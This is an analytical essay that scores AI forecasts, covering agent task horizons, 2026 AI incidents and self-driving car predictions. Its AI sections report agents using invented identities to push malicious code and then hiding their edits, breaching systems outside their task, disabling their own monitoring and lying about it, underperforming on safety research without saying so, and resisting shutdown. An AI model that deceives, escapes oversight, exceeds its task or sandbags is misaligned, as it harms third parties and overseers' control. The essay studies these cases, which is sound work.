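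A little arithmetic shows why the particular goal hardly matters. Suppose an agent will reach its goal with probability p if it keeps running, and cannot reach it if someone stops it, which has probability s. Its overall chance of success is p(1 − s). Suppose it could make sure that nobody stops it, at a cost c in its chance of success, because the effort takes time and might backfire. Its chance would then be p − c, which is the better option whenever

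c < p × s

If p is 0.9 and s is 0.1, avoiding the stop is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of success by less than 0.09. The inequality does not include the goal, so the result is the same for chess, coffee or cancer research.

The argument applies only if the system plans well enough to notice the option, which a thermostat doesn't, and gives little weight to anything except the goal. A good accountant could also meet more deadlines by forging signatures, but doesn't because they care about other things. If the argument is right, trouble should become more likely as planning improves, unless training also gives systems other considerations that hold them back.

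Brooks (2017) replied to a version of this argument in which a machine told to make paper clips converts the whole universe into them. He said that no such program could exist, because one smart enough to subvert human society to achieve an assigned goal would also understand the problems it was causing people. He is probably right that it would understand, but the argument doesn't require the machine to misunderstand anything. A machine could know that people object and proceed anyway. Experiments can test whether real systems do that.

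### Four statements to check

The debate involves four separate claims about what AI systems do. None originally included a date, so the scorer added the criteria below.

| Statement | What would settle it | Verdict in December 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems carry out long tasks alone | An agent succeeds at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a working day | Right, for tasks with a checkable result | High |
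| AI systems take harmful steps that nobody asked for | Without an instruction to do harm, an agent acts against real people or their systems, outside its task | Right | High |
| AI systems keep up goals over time by themselves | A system pursues for at least a month an aim that no person set or renewed | Still open | Medium |
| Such systems threaten humanity | People lose control of AI, with deaths or loss of power on a global scale | Still open | High |

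The one-month minimum in the third row is arbitrary, but some minimum is necessary, and so is the condition about who set the aim. Anyone can tell an agent to make money and leave it running for a year. That goal would be long-lasting, but it would not be the agent's own, because a person set it.

### How long a task agents can finish

In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student a month into a first programming course. The most widely used measure of progress since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the task as quickly as they can and takes an average of the successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, working alone up to a limit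 on time and text. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 (an illustrative value), the curve gives a 77% chance of success on a three-hour task, 23% on a 48-hour task, and 80% on a 2.4-hour task.

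METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a "time horizon", despite its name, measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

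| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete, their time horizon, doubled about every seven months. It forecast agents that could do a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend lasted another two to four years. At that pace, starting from GPT-5, the horizon would have reached about four hours by February 2026, which is below the lower end of the range for Opus 4.6. Even Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 already looked much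 too conservative seven weeks after she made it.

The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from one set of runs, in which the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considered none of the figures robust. By then it was also running out of hard tasks, with only five of its 228 taking people 16 hours or more.

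METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

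Critics have questioned both the time-horizon scale and its relevance to ordinary work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. The early growth from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than the growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

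*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the METR trend with data OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. It extended the trend to September 2026 using a general index of benchmark scores, which gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. METR never measured the 26.7 hours, and some of the staff's requests may have been impossible for anyone, but these two problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described a separate test by the research group Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own work. None met its standard for an employee.

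The verdict in the table therefore covers only tasks with a checkable result. For these, the working-day criterion is met even if every run in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated counts as a failure. The AI100 panel and Brooks might not have objected, since an agent that finishes a long assignment has operational autonomy but may have no goals of its own.

### Harmful steps that nobody asked for

In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its tests had been acting against real people. The agents had been assigned to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had left them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

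AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

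Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it did so to finish its assignment. It also pointed to the difficulty of the task and to a mistake in the instructions that, in a number of runs, led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had also not told the agent to leave outsiders alone, an instruction that had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

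Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, under these conditions, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run out of 35.

Whether the agent believed the people were real matters to the dispute with Brooks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. The model often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to AISI (2026), telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Other companies' models gave similar but weaker results.

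This is close to what Brooks ruled out in 2017, on a very small scale. The model could identify the harm when asked, but this did not stop it. His 2014 list of requirements has aged badly too. The agent needed no hands, because software tools were enough, and it had some idea of how to manipulate people, although the maintainer was not fooled. Brooks expected machines to be hardly aware of us even 30 years later, but for software that forecast failed after 12 years.

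Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions, the first in January 2026, when Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but had then connected them by mistake. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This is reassuring, though most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar.

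By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian government portal for health-insurance data. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Later in October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

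Omohundro predicted that his chess robot would break into other machines, gather resources and resist being switched off. The incidents of 2026 include many break-ins, but there is less sign of resistance. The two monitoring cases come nearest to it. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research also reported that, in laboratory tests, some OpenAI models had interfered with a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a set of problems. But none of AISI's agents tried to break out of its test environment or attack its systems, and the staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm.

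### Goals that last

The unsanctioned activity by agents in AISI's test ran from 25 to 28 July. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. The effort therefore continued after the run that began it had ended, without anyone having arranged this. However, AISI had given all of these agents the same assignment, so the effort lasted only as long as people kept starting runs.

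The best evidence that a system has a goal of its own would be an aim that appears across unrelated assignments. Apollo Research reported something of this kind in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions during training would affect later versions of itself. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A system that protects its goals from training comes close to what "self-sustaining" means, though GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally and about goals it attributed to its developers.

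OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a more consistent pattern. Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as research on making AI more capable, but about 10% in matched tasks presented as safety research. It did not disclose that it was doing worse work. The gap was associated with ethical doubts about the research and grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Seven months earlier, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had tested four leading models for sabotage of research and confirmed none. Both findings can be correct, since they concern different models and tests, but the earlier one no longer represents the whole field.

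GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is a preference that nobody assigned. It affected many separate tasks, but it isn't a project that the model carried from week to week. No published case meets the one-month criterion, so the claim remains unresolved.

#### The AI100 sentence

The panel's forecast about "intent" is too vague to score, because the panel gave no test for intent and people disagree about whether a program's written reasoning is evidence of it. The forecast about goals can be scored once "near future" is defined as a number of years. The panel reported in September 2016, so a five-year window runs to September 2021 and a ten-year window to September 2026.

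| "Near future" | An aim nobody set, kept up for a month | Any unassigned aim, kept up for days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Right, high confidence | Right, high confidence |
| 10 years | Right, medium confidence | Too late (it came sooner than the panel implied), low confidence |

The panel's claim clearly held after five years, since language models in 2021 mostly answered one prompt at a time. After ten years, the result depends on how the July incident is interpreted. The claim failed two months before the deadline if getting malicious code into a stranger's project was an aim in its own right, but it held if this was a step in the assigned task. The second reading fits the panel's words better, since "self-sustaining" suggests a goal that would survive the end of the assignment. If the horizon is the panel's own date of 2030, the strict version of the claim is still open.

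### The sceptics' reply

OpenAI said that its agents' interference with monitoring might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. On this view, agents sometimes carry on when a sensible person would stop and ask, because training has rewarded them for finishing tasks. This probably explains most of the incidents, including AISI's. It supports Etzioni and Brooks's claim that AI has no goals of its own, because an over-persistent agent is still pursuing somebody else's goal. But it doesn't support the inference from "no will" to "no danger", since over-persistence alone made Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot dangerous.

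Imitation is another possible explanation. Models learn from human writing, in which hackers invent false identities and fictional computers turn on their makers, so an agent in a hacking exercise may be continuing the story. The rate of attacks didn't fall when AISI's researchers told the model that its target was a real person, which is evidence against imitation as the full explanation. The result doesn't rule it out, because the model could have treated that statement as part of the story.

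Some observers blame the tests. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* says models don't necessarily go rogue on their own but are easy to set up to run an attack. AISI accepts part of this and says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is outside its tests. The portal breach in Australia is harder to blame on the tests, since it reached a real government system.

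Newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of AISI's test, which suggests that training can reduce the problem, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. If it came from awareness, it might not carry over to ordinary use.

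Finally, people still start and pay for every run. No agent in these cases launched itself or bought its own computing power, and AISI could end the episode by switching off some machines. This human control is the strongest part of the sceptics' case in 2026 and the reason the third statement remains open. But it works as a safeguard only if somebody is watching. Nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the fourth day.

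The commercial argument has aged worse. Customers want obedient machines, as the Marginal Revolution post assumed, but they also want agents that finish difficult tasks without asking for help every few minutes. Companies have trained models heavily to persist, and some of the disobedience seems to be a side effect of that training.

### The warnings of catastrophe

The warnings that AI might end humanity have been neither confirmed nor refuted, and no AI system has caused harm on anything like that scale. The incidents support one premise of those warnings, that an ordinary assignment can lead a capable agent to harm people. They provide little evidence about whether such harm could become global, which would require far more capable systems and the failure of many human defences.

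Most of the famous warnings included no date. Elon Musk's remark that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and Stephen Hawking's statement that full AI "could" end the human race can be confirmed but not refuted, because the catastrophe could always come later. Brooks took the opposite view, that nobody needed to worry for a few hundred years, which can't be confirmed in the lifetime of anyone now living. Etzioni was more moderate than his reputation. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years or more. His view is consistent with a catastrophe in 2070 and also with none at all.

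Musk gave a date once, in a comment that appeared briefly in November 2014 in the same Edge discussion to which Russell had contributed. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most", which meant by November 2019 or November 2024. He said that he did not mean narrow AI, so deaths in partly automated cars, including Tesla's, don't count.

If "seriously dangerous" means a catastrophe, we can say with high confidence that the claim was too early. A more generous reader might count a general-purpose system that acts against real people or organisations without permission. The first of the four cases that Anthropic disclosed dates from January 2026, about 14 months after Musk's longer limit of ten years. By that standard, the claim was slightly too early, since the wait was about 11.2 years (a time ratio of 0.9), but it did far better than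 forecasts that put such events centuries away. Musk could also say that he was predicting when the risk would arise, not when the event would happen, but then nothing could have counted against his claim.

The mechanism in Hawking's warning, AI that redesigns itself ever faster, is easier to check than his conclusion. According to Newsroom America, METR reported in a heavily redacted November 2026 study that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. People were still directing the work. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Faster progress with human researchers in charge is only part of what Hawking described, so this claim is still open too.

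## Claims that cars would soon drive themselves

Forecasts about self-driving cars usually included a date, unlike warnings about machines with goals of their own, which rarely did. Between 2014 and 2016, carmakers, technology companies and ride-hailing firms named the year their vehicles would stop needing a driver, and most of those years have passed. Nearly all of the forecasts were wrong, although driverless taxis now carry passengers every day in more than a dozen US cities.

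Many disputes about these forecasts depend on what "self-driving" means. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. At Level 1 the car controls either its speed or its steering. At Level 2 it controls both, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the driver can look away in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, for example inside one city in good weather. A Level 5 car could go anywhere a person could drive. People have used "self-driving" for everything from Level 2 upwards.

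### The dated forecasts

| Speaker and date | Claim | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence | About September 2019 | Too early, high confidence |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Too early, high confidence |
| Baidu, January 2016 | A large number of self-driving cars on the road within three years | January 2019 | Too early, high confidence |
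| Business Insider, June 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | Too early for cars without drivers, high confidence |
| Ford, August 2016 | Fully self-driving vehicles | 2021 | Too early, high confidence |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous vehicles within five years | September 2021 | Too early, high confidence |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Private car ownership all but over in major US cities | 2025 | Too early, high confidence |
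| AI100, September 2016 | Autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace" | "Soon", read as 2021 or 2030 | Too early for 2021, still open for 2030 |

Urmson, who ran Google's car project, said in a TED talk that his son could get a licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. This was more an ambition than a forecast, but it had a date. When that date came, Waymo, the company that Google's project had become, was running a few cars with nobody at the wheel, only in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Brooks (2020) noted in a yearly review of his own forecasts that the service had about 1,500 monthly users, didn't run in the rain, and had a remote safety driver for every ride.

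Musk gave his two-year figure to *Fortune* magazine. He had said five or six years in October 2014, and in June 2016 he said less than two, calling autonomous driving "a solved problem". If "complete autonomy" means a car that can drive itself anywhere, no such car exists after eleven years, so the time ratio is at most 0.18.

Ford aimed to have a Level 4 vehicle for ride-hailing in 2021, and BMW named the same year for a self-driving model. In 2022, Ford shut down Argo AI, the company that was building its driving system. Zimmer, Lyft's president, published both of his forecasts in one essay. They were much more ambitious than their dates suggested, because even if the technology had been ready in 2021, replacing most of a ride-hailing fleet would have taken years.

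The Business Insider figure is the hardest to judge. The article counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer with limited or no driver interaction, which includes Level 2 cars. Level 2 features were common in new cars by 2020, so the forecast may have been right by that definition. But AI100 cited it as a prediction that self-driving cars would be "widely adopted by 2020", and few readers would have taken that to mean cars whose drivers had to keep watching the road.

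The table interprets the panel's "soon" in two ways, as a short period and as a longer one. The panel was writing about the typical North American city, which had no driverless cars for hire in 2021. Most such cities still have none.

### More cautious voices

Urmson became more careful. At a festival in Austin in March 2016, he said that newspaper estimates of the wait ranged from three years to thirty, and that both ends were partly right. Google would start where the weather was good and the roads were easy, and reach harder places much later. This is roughly what happened, with the first rides without a driver in Chandler coming about three and a half years after he spoke.

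The same month, Missy Cummings, a Duke University engineer and former fighter pilot, told a US Senate committee that self-driving cars were not ready for widespread use, and certainly not with the driver's seat empty. She was accurately describing 2016, not making a forecast. Steven Shladover, who had worked on automated driving at the University of California, Berkeley, for decades, predicted in *Scientific American* that cars able to drive themselves in every situation (Level 5) would not arrive until about 2075. The taxis of 2026 are not Level 5, so his claim is still open.

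Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had advised Google's car project, made the most precise forecast. At a *Wired* event in London in 2013, someone asked him when robotaxis (driverless taxis) would reach the city, and he answered 22 June 2026. He explained in *Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026) that he meant the exact day as a joke but based the year on what he expected. As the day approached, three companies were waiting for regulators to let them start.

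Strictly, Templeton's forecast was slightly too early, because the cars in London were still waiting for permission to carry passengers. But even if Londoners had to wait until the end of 2027, the time ratio would be about 0.9, far better than any company's in the table. One close forecast is weak evidence of skill, since people remember the forecasts that came close. Still, Templeton allowed nearly thirteen years for something that executives were promising in two to five.

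### What forecasting crowds expected

On 31 December 2015, the same month as Musk's two-year forecast, zavaindar (2015) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus almost the same question in *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*. The 198 people who answered gave it a 35% chance, and it resolved No in January 2018. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.35 − 0)² = 0.12. Someone who trusted Musk enough to say 80% would have scored 0.64. The crowd correctly thought No was more likely, though 35% looks high now.

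Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting tournaments, held a contest on vehicle innovations from April to December 2016. According to Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde's later report, *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, 1,530 forecasters made about 9,500 forecasts on 13 questions. Four questions were about autonomous vehicles. The three on safety, technology and policy resolved in the direction of faster change, while the one on testing resolved in the direction of slower change. The crowd's view matched the outcome from the start on only four of the 13 questions, and moved towards the right answer on the others while they were open. Updating in this way is useful, but the contest did not test whether forecasters could predict developments five years ahead.

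In the second contest, in 2017–18, the crowd initially leaned optimistic on six of the eight questions about autonomous vehicles, and five of the eight resolved against the optimists. Its clearest miss, however, was too pessimistic. It gave a 15% chance that Waymo would open a driverless service to the public before July 2018, but the organisers resolved the question as Yes in March, for a Brier score of 0.72.

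The crowd may have been unlucky in how the question was judged, because the verdict depends on what counts as a service. The robot hands promised for 2025 raise a similar problem of definition. By Brooks's account, the Chandler service began with a few hundred people whom Waymo had already approved, and it was still not open to the general public at the end of 2019. If the question had resolved as No, the crowd's 15% forecast would have scored 0.02.

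### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo is the clear leader in the United States. It began taking riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Counts vary with what people include, and some reports had already given 15 in August. Waymo often opens access to a new city gradually. San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio opened to anyone with the app only on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

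The best figures on use come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day, 50% more than a year earlier. But the total for July to September was 3% below the previous quarter, probably in part because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months.

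Waymo also publishes a comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of average drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

These figures come from Waymo itself, but they are more reliable than that suggests because they rest on crash reports that federal rules require, and Waymo lists the reports it used so that others can repeat the calculations. For serious injuries, the human figure includes only crashes that the police recorded, which, if anything, makes human drivers look safer than they are. However, the comparison is with the average driver, which includes drunk drivers, and it leaves out freeways. The cars also drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in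 advance, a limit that analysts raised in a report by Quartz (2026). The data strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on those roads, but not that they would be safer on a snowy country lane.

Tesla started much later, in June 2025, when it offered its first paid rides in 10 to 12 cars with a Tesla employee on board. More than a year later, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin fleet seemed to be running without supervision. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that this total may include supervised driving.

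Tesla's robotaxi fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles. In April 2019, Musk had promised a million robotaxis for 2020. Some of the vehicles are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. In early December, the Cybercabs were carrying passengers only in Austin and Dallas. The software Tesla sells to ordinary owners is a separate product and still has "Supervised" in its name.

China has several large fleets. Pony AI told Fortune (2026) in March that its cars each gave 26 rides a day, for a daily total of more than 25,000, which implies a fleet of about 1,000. It also operates in the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Singapore. The "large number" of self-driving cars that Baidu predicted has therefore arrived in China, but it took two or three times as long as the company expected. Waymo has cars in London and Tokyo, but its international expansion was still to come in September (Holt, 2026,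 *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*).

### The people who help from a distance

A taxi with an empty driver's seat may still depend on people. Brooks describes three groups who intervene with Waymo's cars: customer agents who take calls from passengers, staff who send the cars commands, and gig workers. A command might tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, or to turn left when it keeps trying to turn right. He argues that this reliance on people falls short of companies' promise that the cars would drive themselves.

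In the Californian data, the cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times between July and September, or about four times for every 100 rides. But the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. Hubbard gives a rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, and the average trip was 4.25 miles. If stops are equally common with and without passengers, a rider would experience one on about two of every 100 trips.

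On that evidence, Waymo's cars have high but not complete operational autonomy. The staff mostly answer questions for cars that have stopped, a much smaller role than the remote safety driver had on every ride in 2019. The number of stops also matters for cost, because it grew in line with the miles driven. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) argues that the rate of human intervention will be the key measure of whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States.

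### Drivers who stop watching

The AI100 panel doubted that half-automated driving was "sustainable", because drivers stop paying attention. Crash investigators have found the same thing repeatedly.

The first death in a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, happened in Florida in May 2016. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's overreliance on automation as part of the cause. After another fatal Autopilot crash, in California in March 2018, the board concluded that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. Five days before the California crash, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the paid safety operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone.

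In 2024 the US road-safety regulator closed an investigation of Autopilot. It found 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings.

The panel was very likely right about attention. Crash investigations can't show how often drivers stop paying attention, because they leave out trips on which a driver looked away and nothing happened. They also don't show whether Level 2 cars crash more often overall than ordinary ones.

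Half-automated driving has done well as a business, and one of the targets in Musk's 2025 pay package is 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's supervised system. Google lent early cars to employees and found that some of them dozed or played with their phones at motorway speeds, so it decided to build a car that would not need a driver's attention at all. That choice probably delayed Google by years, but it led to the driverless service that now works.

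### The AI100 panel's other forecasts about transport

The panel's transport pages contain several predictions besides "soon". Most run to 2030, so the verdicts below are partly provisional.

| Forecast | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People would work with self-driving cars in training and operation, including "virtually" | Remote staff assist Waymo's cars every day | Right, high confidence |
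| Ride-hailing would be a major force towards self-driving cars | The main driverless services are taxis, not private cars | Right, high confidence |
| Traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete | Neither has, and robotaxis have caused some jams | Still open, unlikely |
| City-dwellers would own fewer cars and live further from work | Driverless taxis are too few to have much effect | Still open |
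| Widely used vehicles would look and work much as in 2016 | Tesla's Cybercab is an exception, in a few cities | Still open, likely |

The panel also warned that empty vehicles might add to the total miles driven, and this concern was justified. Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider between July and September, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Taxis with human drivers also cruise empty, so not all of these miles are new traffic, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the panel's more optimistic forecast about traffic jams.

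The panel was less accurate about how the cars would arrive. It thought that once the hardware was safe and robust, self-driving cars might enter daily life so suddenly that they surprised the public. The hardware did improve, and Fortune reports that the Chinese firm Hesai has cut the price of lidar, the laser sensor that most robotaxis rely on, by 99.5%. But the cars came slowly, one city at a time, because hardware was not the main obstacle.

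### Why the dates were missed

Most driving is routine, and a car can learn it fairly quickly. The hard part is handling events that are rare for one driver but common for a fleet. Many people drive less than a million miles in a lifetime, but Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in three months, so a situation that occurs once in a million miles came up about every three days. Engineers can't list all such situations beforehand. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations that "they have no script to handle".

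Some of the situations that cause problems for driverless cars are ordinary. A power cut and the 4 July crowds both caused trouble in San Francisco, according to DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026). A power cut is particularly difficult because it affects many cars at once, and they may all need help from the same remote staff. Fixes can also fail. Waymo changed its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, but reports of more cases followed. In November 2026 federal regulators were investigating whether the change had worked, and their inquiry covered nearly 2,900 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

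Proving that a car is safe takes even longer than making it safe. Suppose that human drivers cause deaths at a rate of λ per mile. The chance that an equally dangerous car would drive n miles without a death is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the car is better, that chance must be below 5%, which requires

n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers in terms of fatalities. Using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Google's cars had then driven 1.5 million miles, over which human drivers would be expected to cause about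 0.016 deaths, so their record was too short to show anything about fatal crashes, however good the cars were. Waymo reached roughly the required distance in the middle of 2026.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to compare driverless cars with human drivers on them. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's cities, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. But a company has to put its cars on public roads to collect those miles, and regulators want evidence before they allow it. The company therefore has to expand slowly, with a person on board at first.

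Expansion is also expensive. A taxi service needs maps, permits, depots and vehicles for each city, whereas a company can offer a new language model worldwide on the day of its release. In August, California's regulator approved Waymo for a much larger area, 18 counties in all, but the company said it would move in gradually. After more than ten years of work, it can now add territory fairly quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within one week of October.

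Those problems explain why the cars were late, but not why so many executives named dates that were far too close. A near date helps a company attract investors, engineers and customers, and missing it has few consequences. Tesla investors sued over Musk's timelines, but a judge dismissed the case in September 2024, according to *List of predictions for autonomous Tesla vehicles by Elon Musk*. The judge accepted the company's argument that Musk's statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. The dismissal left the investors free to try again, but the company's defence is a reason to give his timelines little weight.

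Tesla's record suggests that regulators were not the main cause of the delay, though Musk often said they might cause one. Most of the company's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are lighter than in other states, and even there Tesla needed people in the cars until 2026.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

The disappointment made some later forecasters too pessimistic. In March 2023 the research firm GlobalData said it could be closer to 2035 before the world saw "any meaningful deployments" of fully self-driving vehicles. Waymo's 1.5 million rides in one month in one state are surely meaningful, and they came about nine years before 2035.

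Brooks made a similar mistake in January 2018, when he published dated forecasts to counter what he saw as irrational exuberance. Several have held up well. He correctly said that driverless taxis would not operate in ten major US cities before 2025. His forecast that they would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028 is still open but looks likely to hold. But he also said that no service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. He had allowed at least 14 years and it took about six and a half, a time ratio of at least 2.2.

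Waymo's use of remote staff does little to excuse Brooks's error, since he later agreed to count services with such staff when scoring his forecast about 50 cities. He seems to have gone wrong by assuming that the first services would use marked stops, rather like a bus. He expected these from 2022 at the earliest and allowed another ten years before cars could pick people up anywhere, but Waymo largely skipped the stage with marked stops.

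## Claims about how much human oversight would be needed: radiology, weapons and office work

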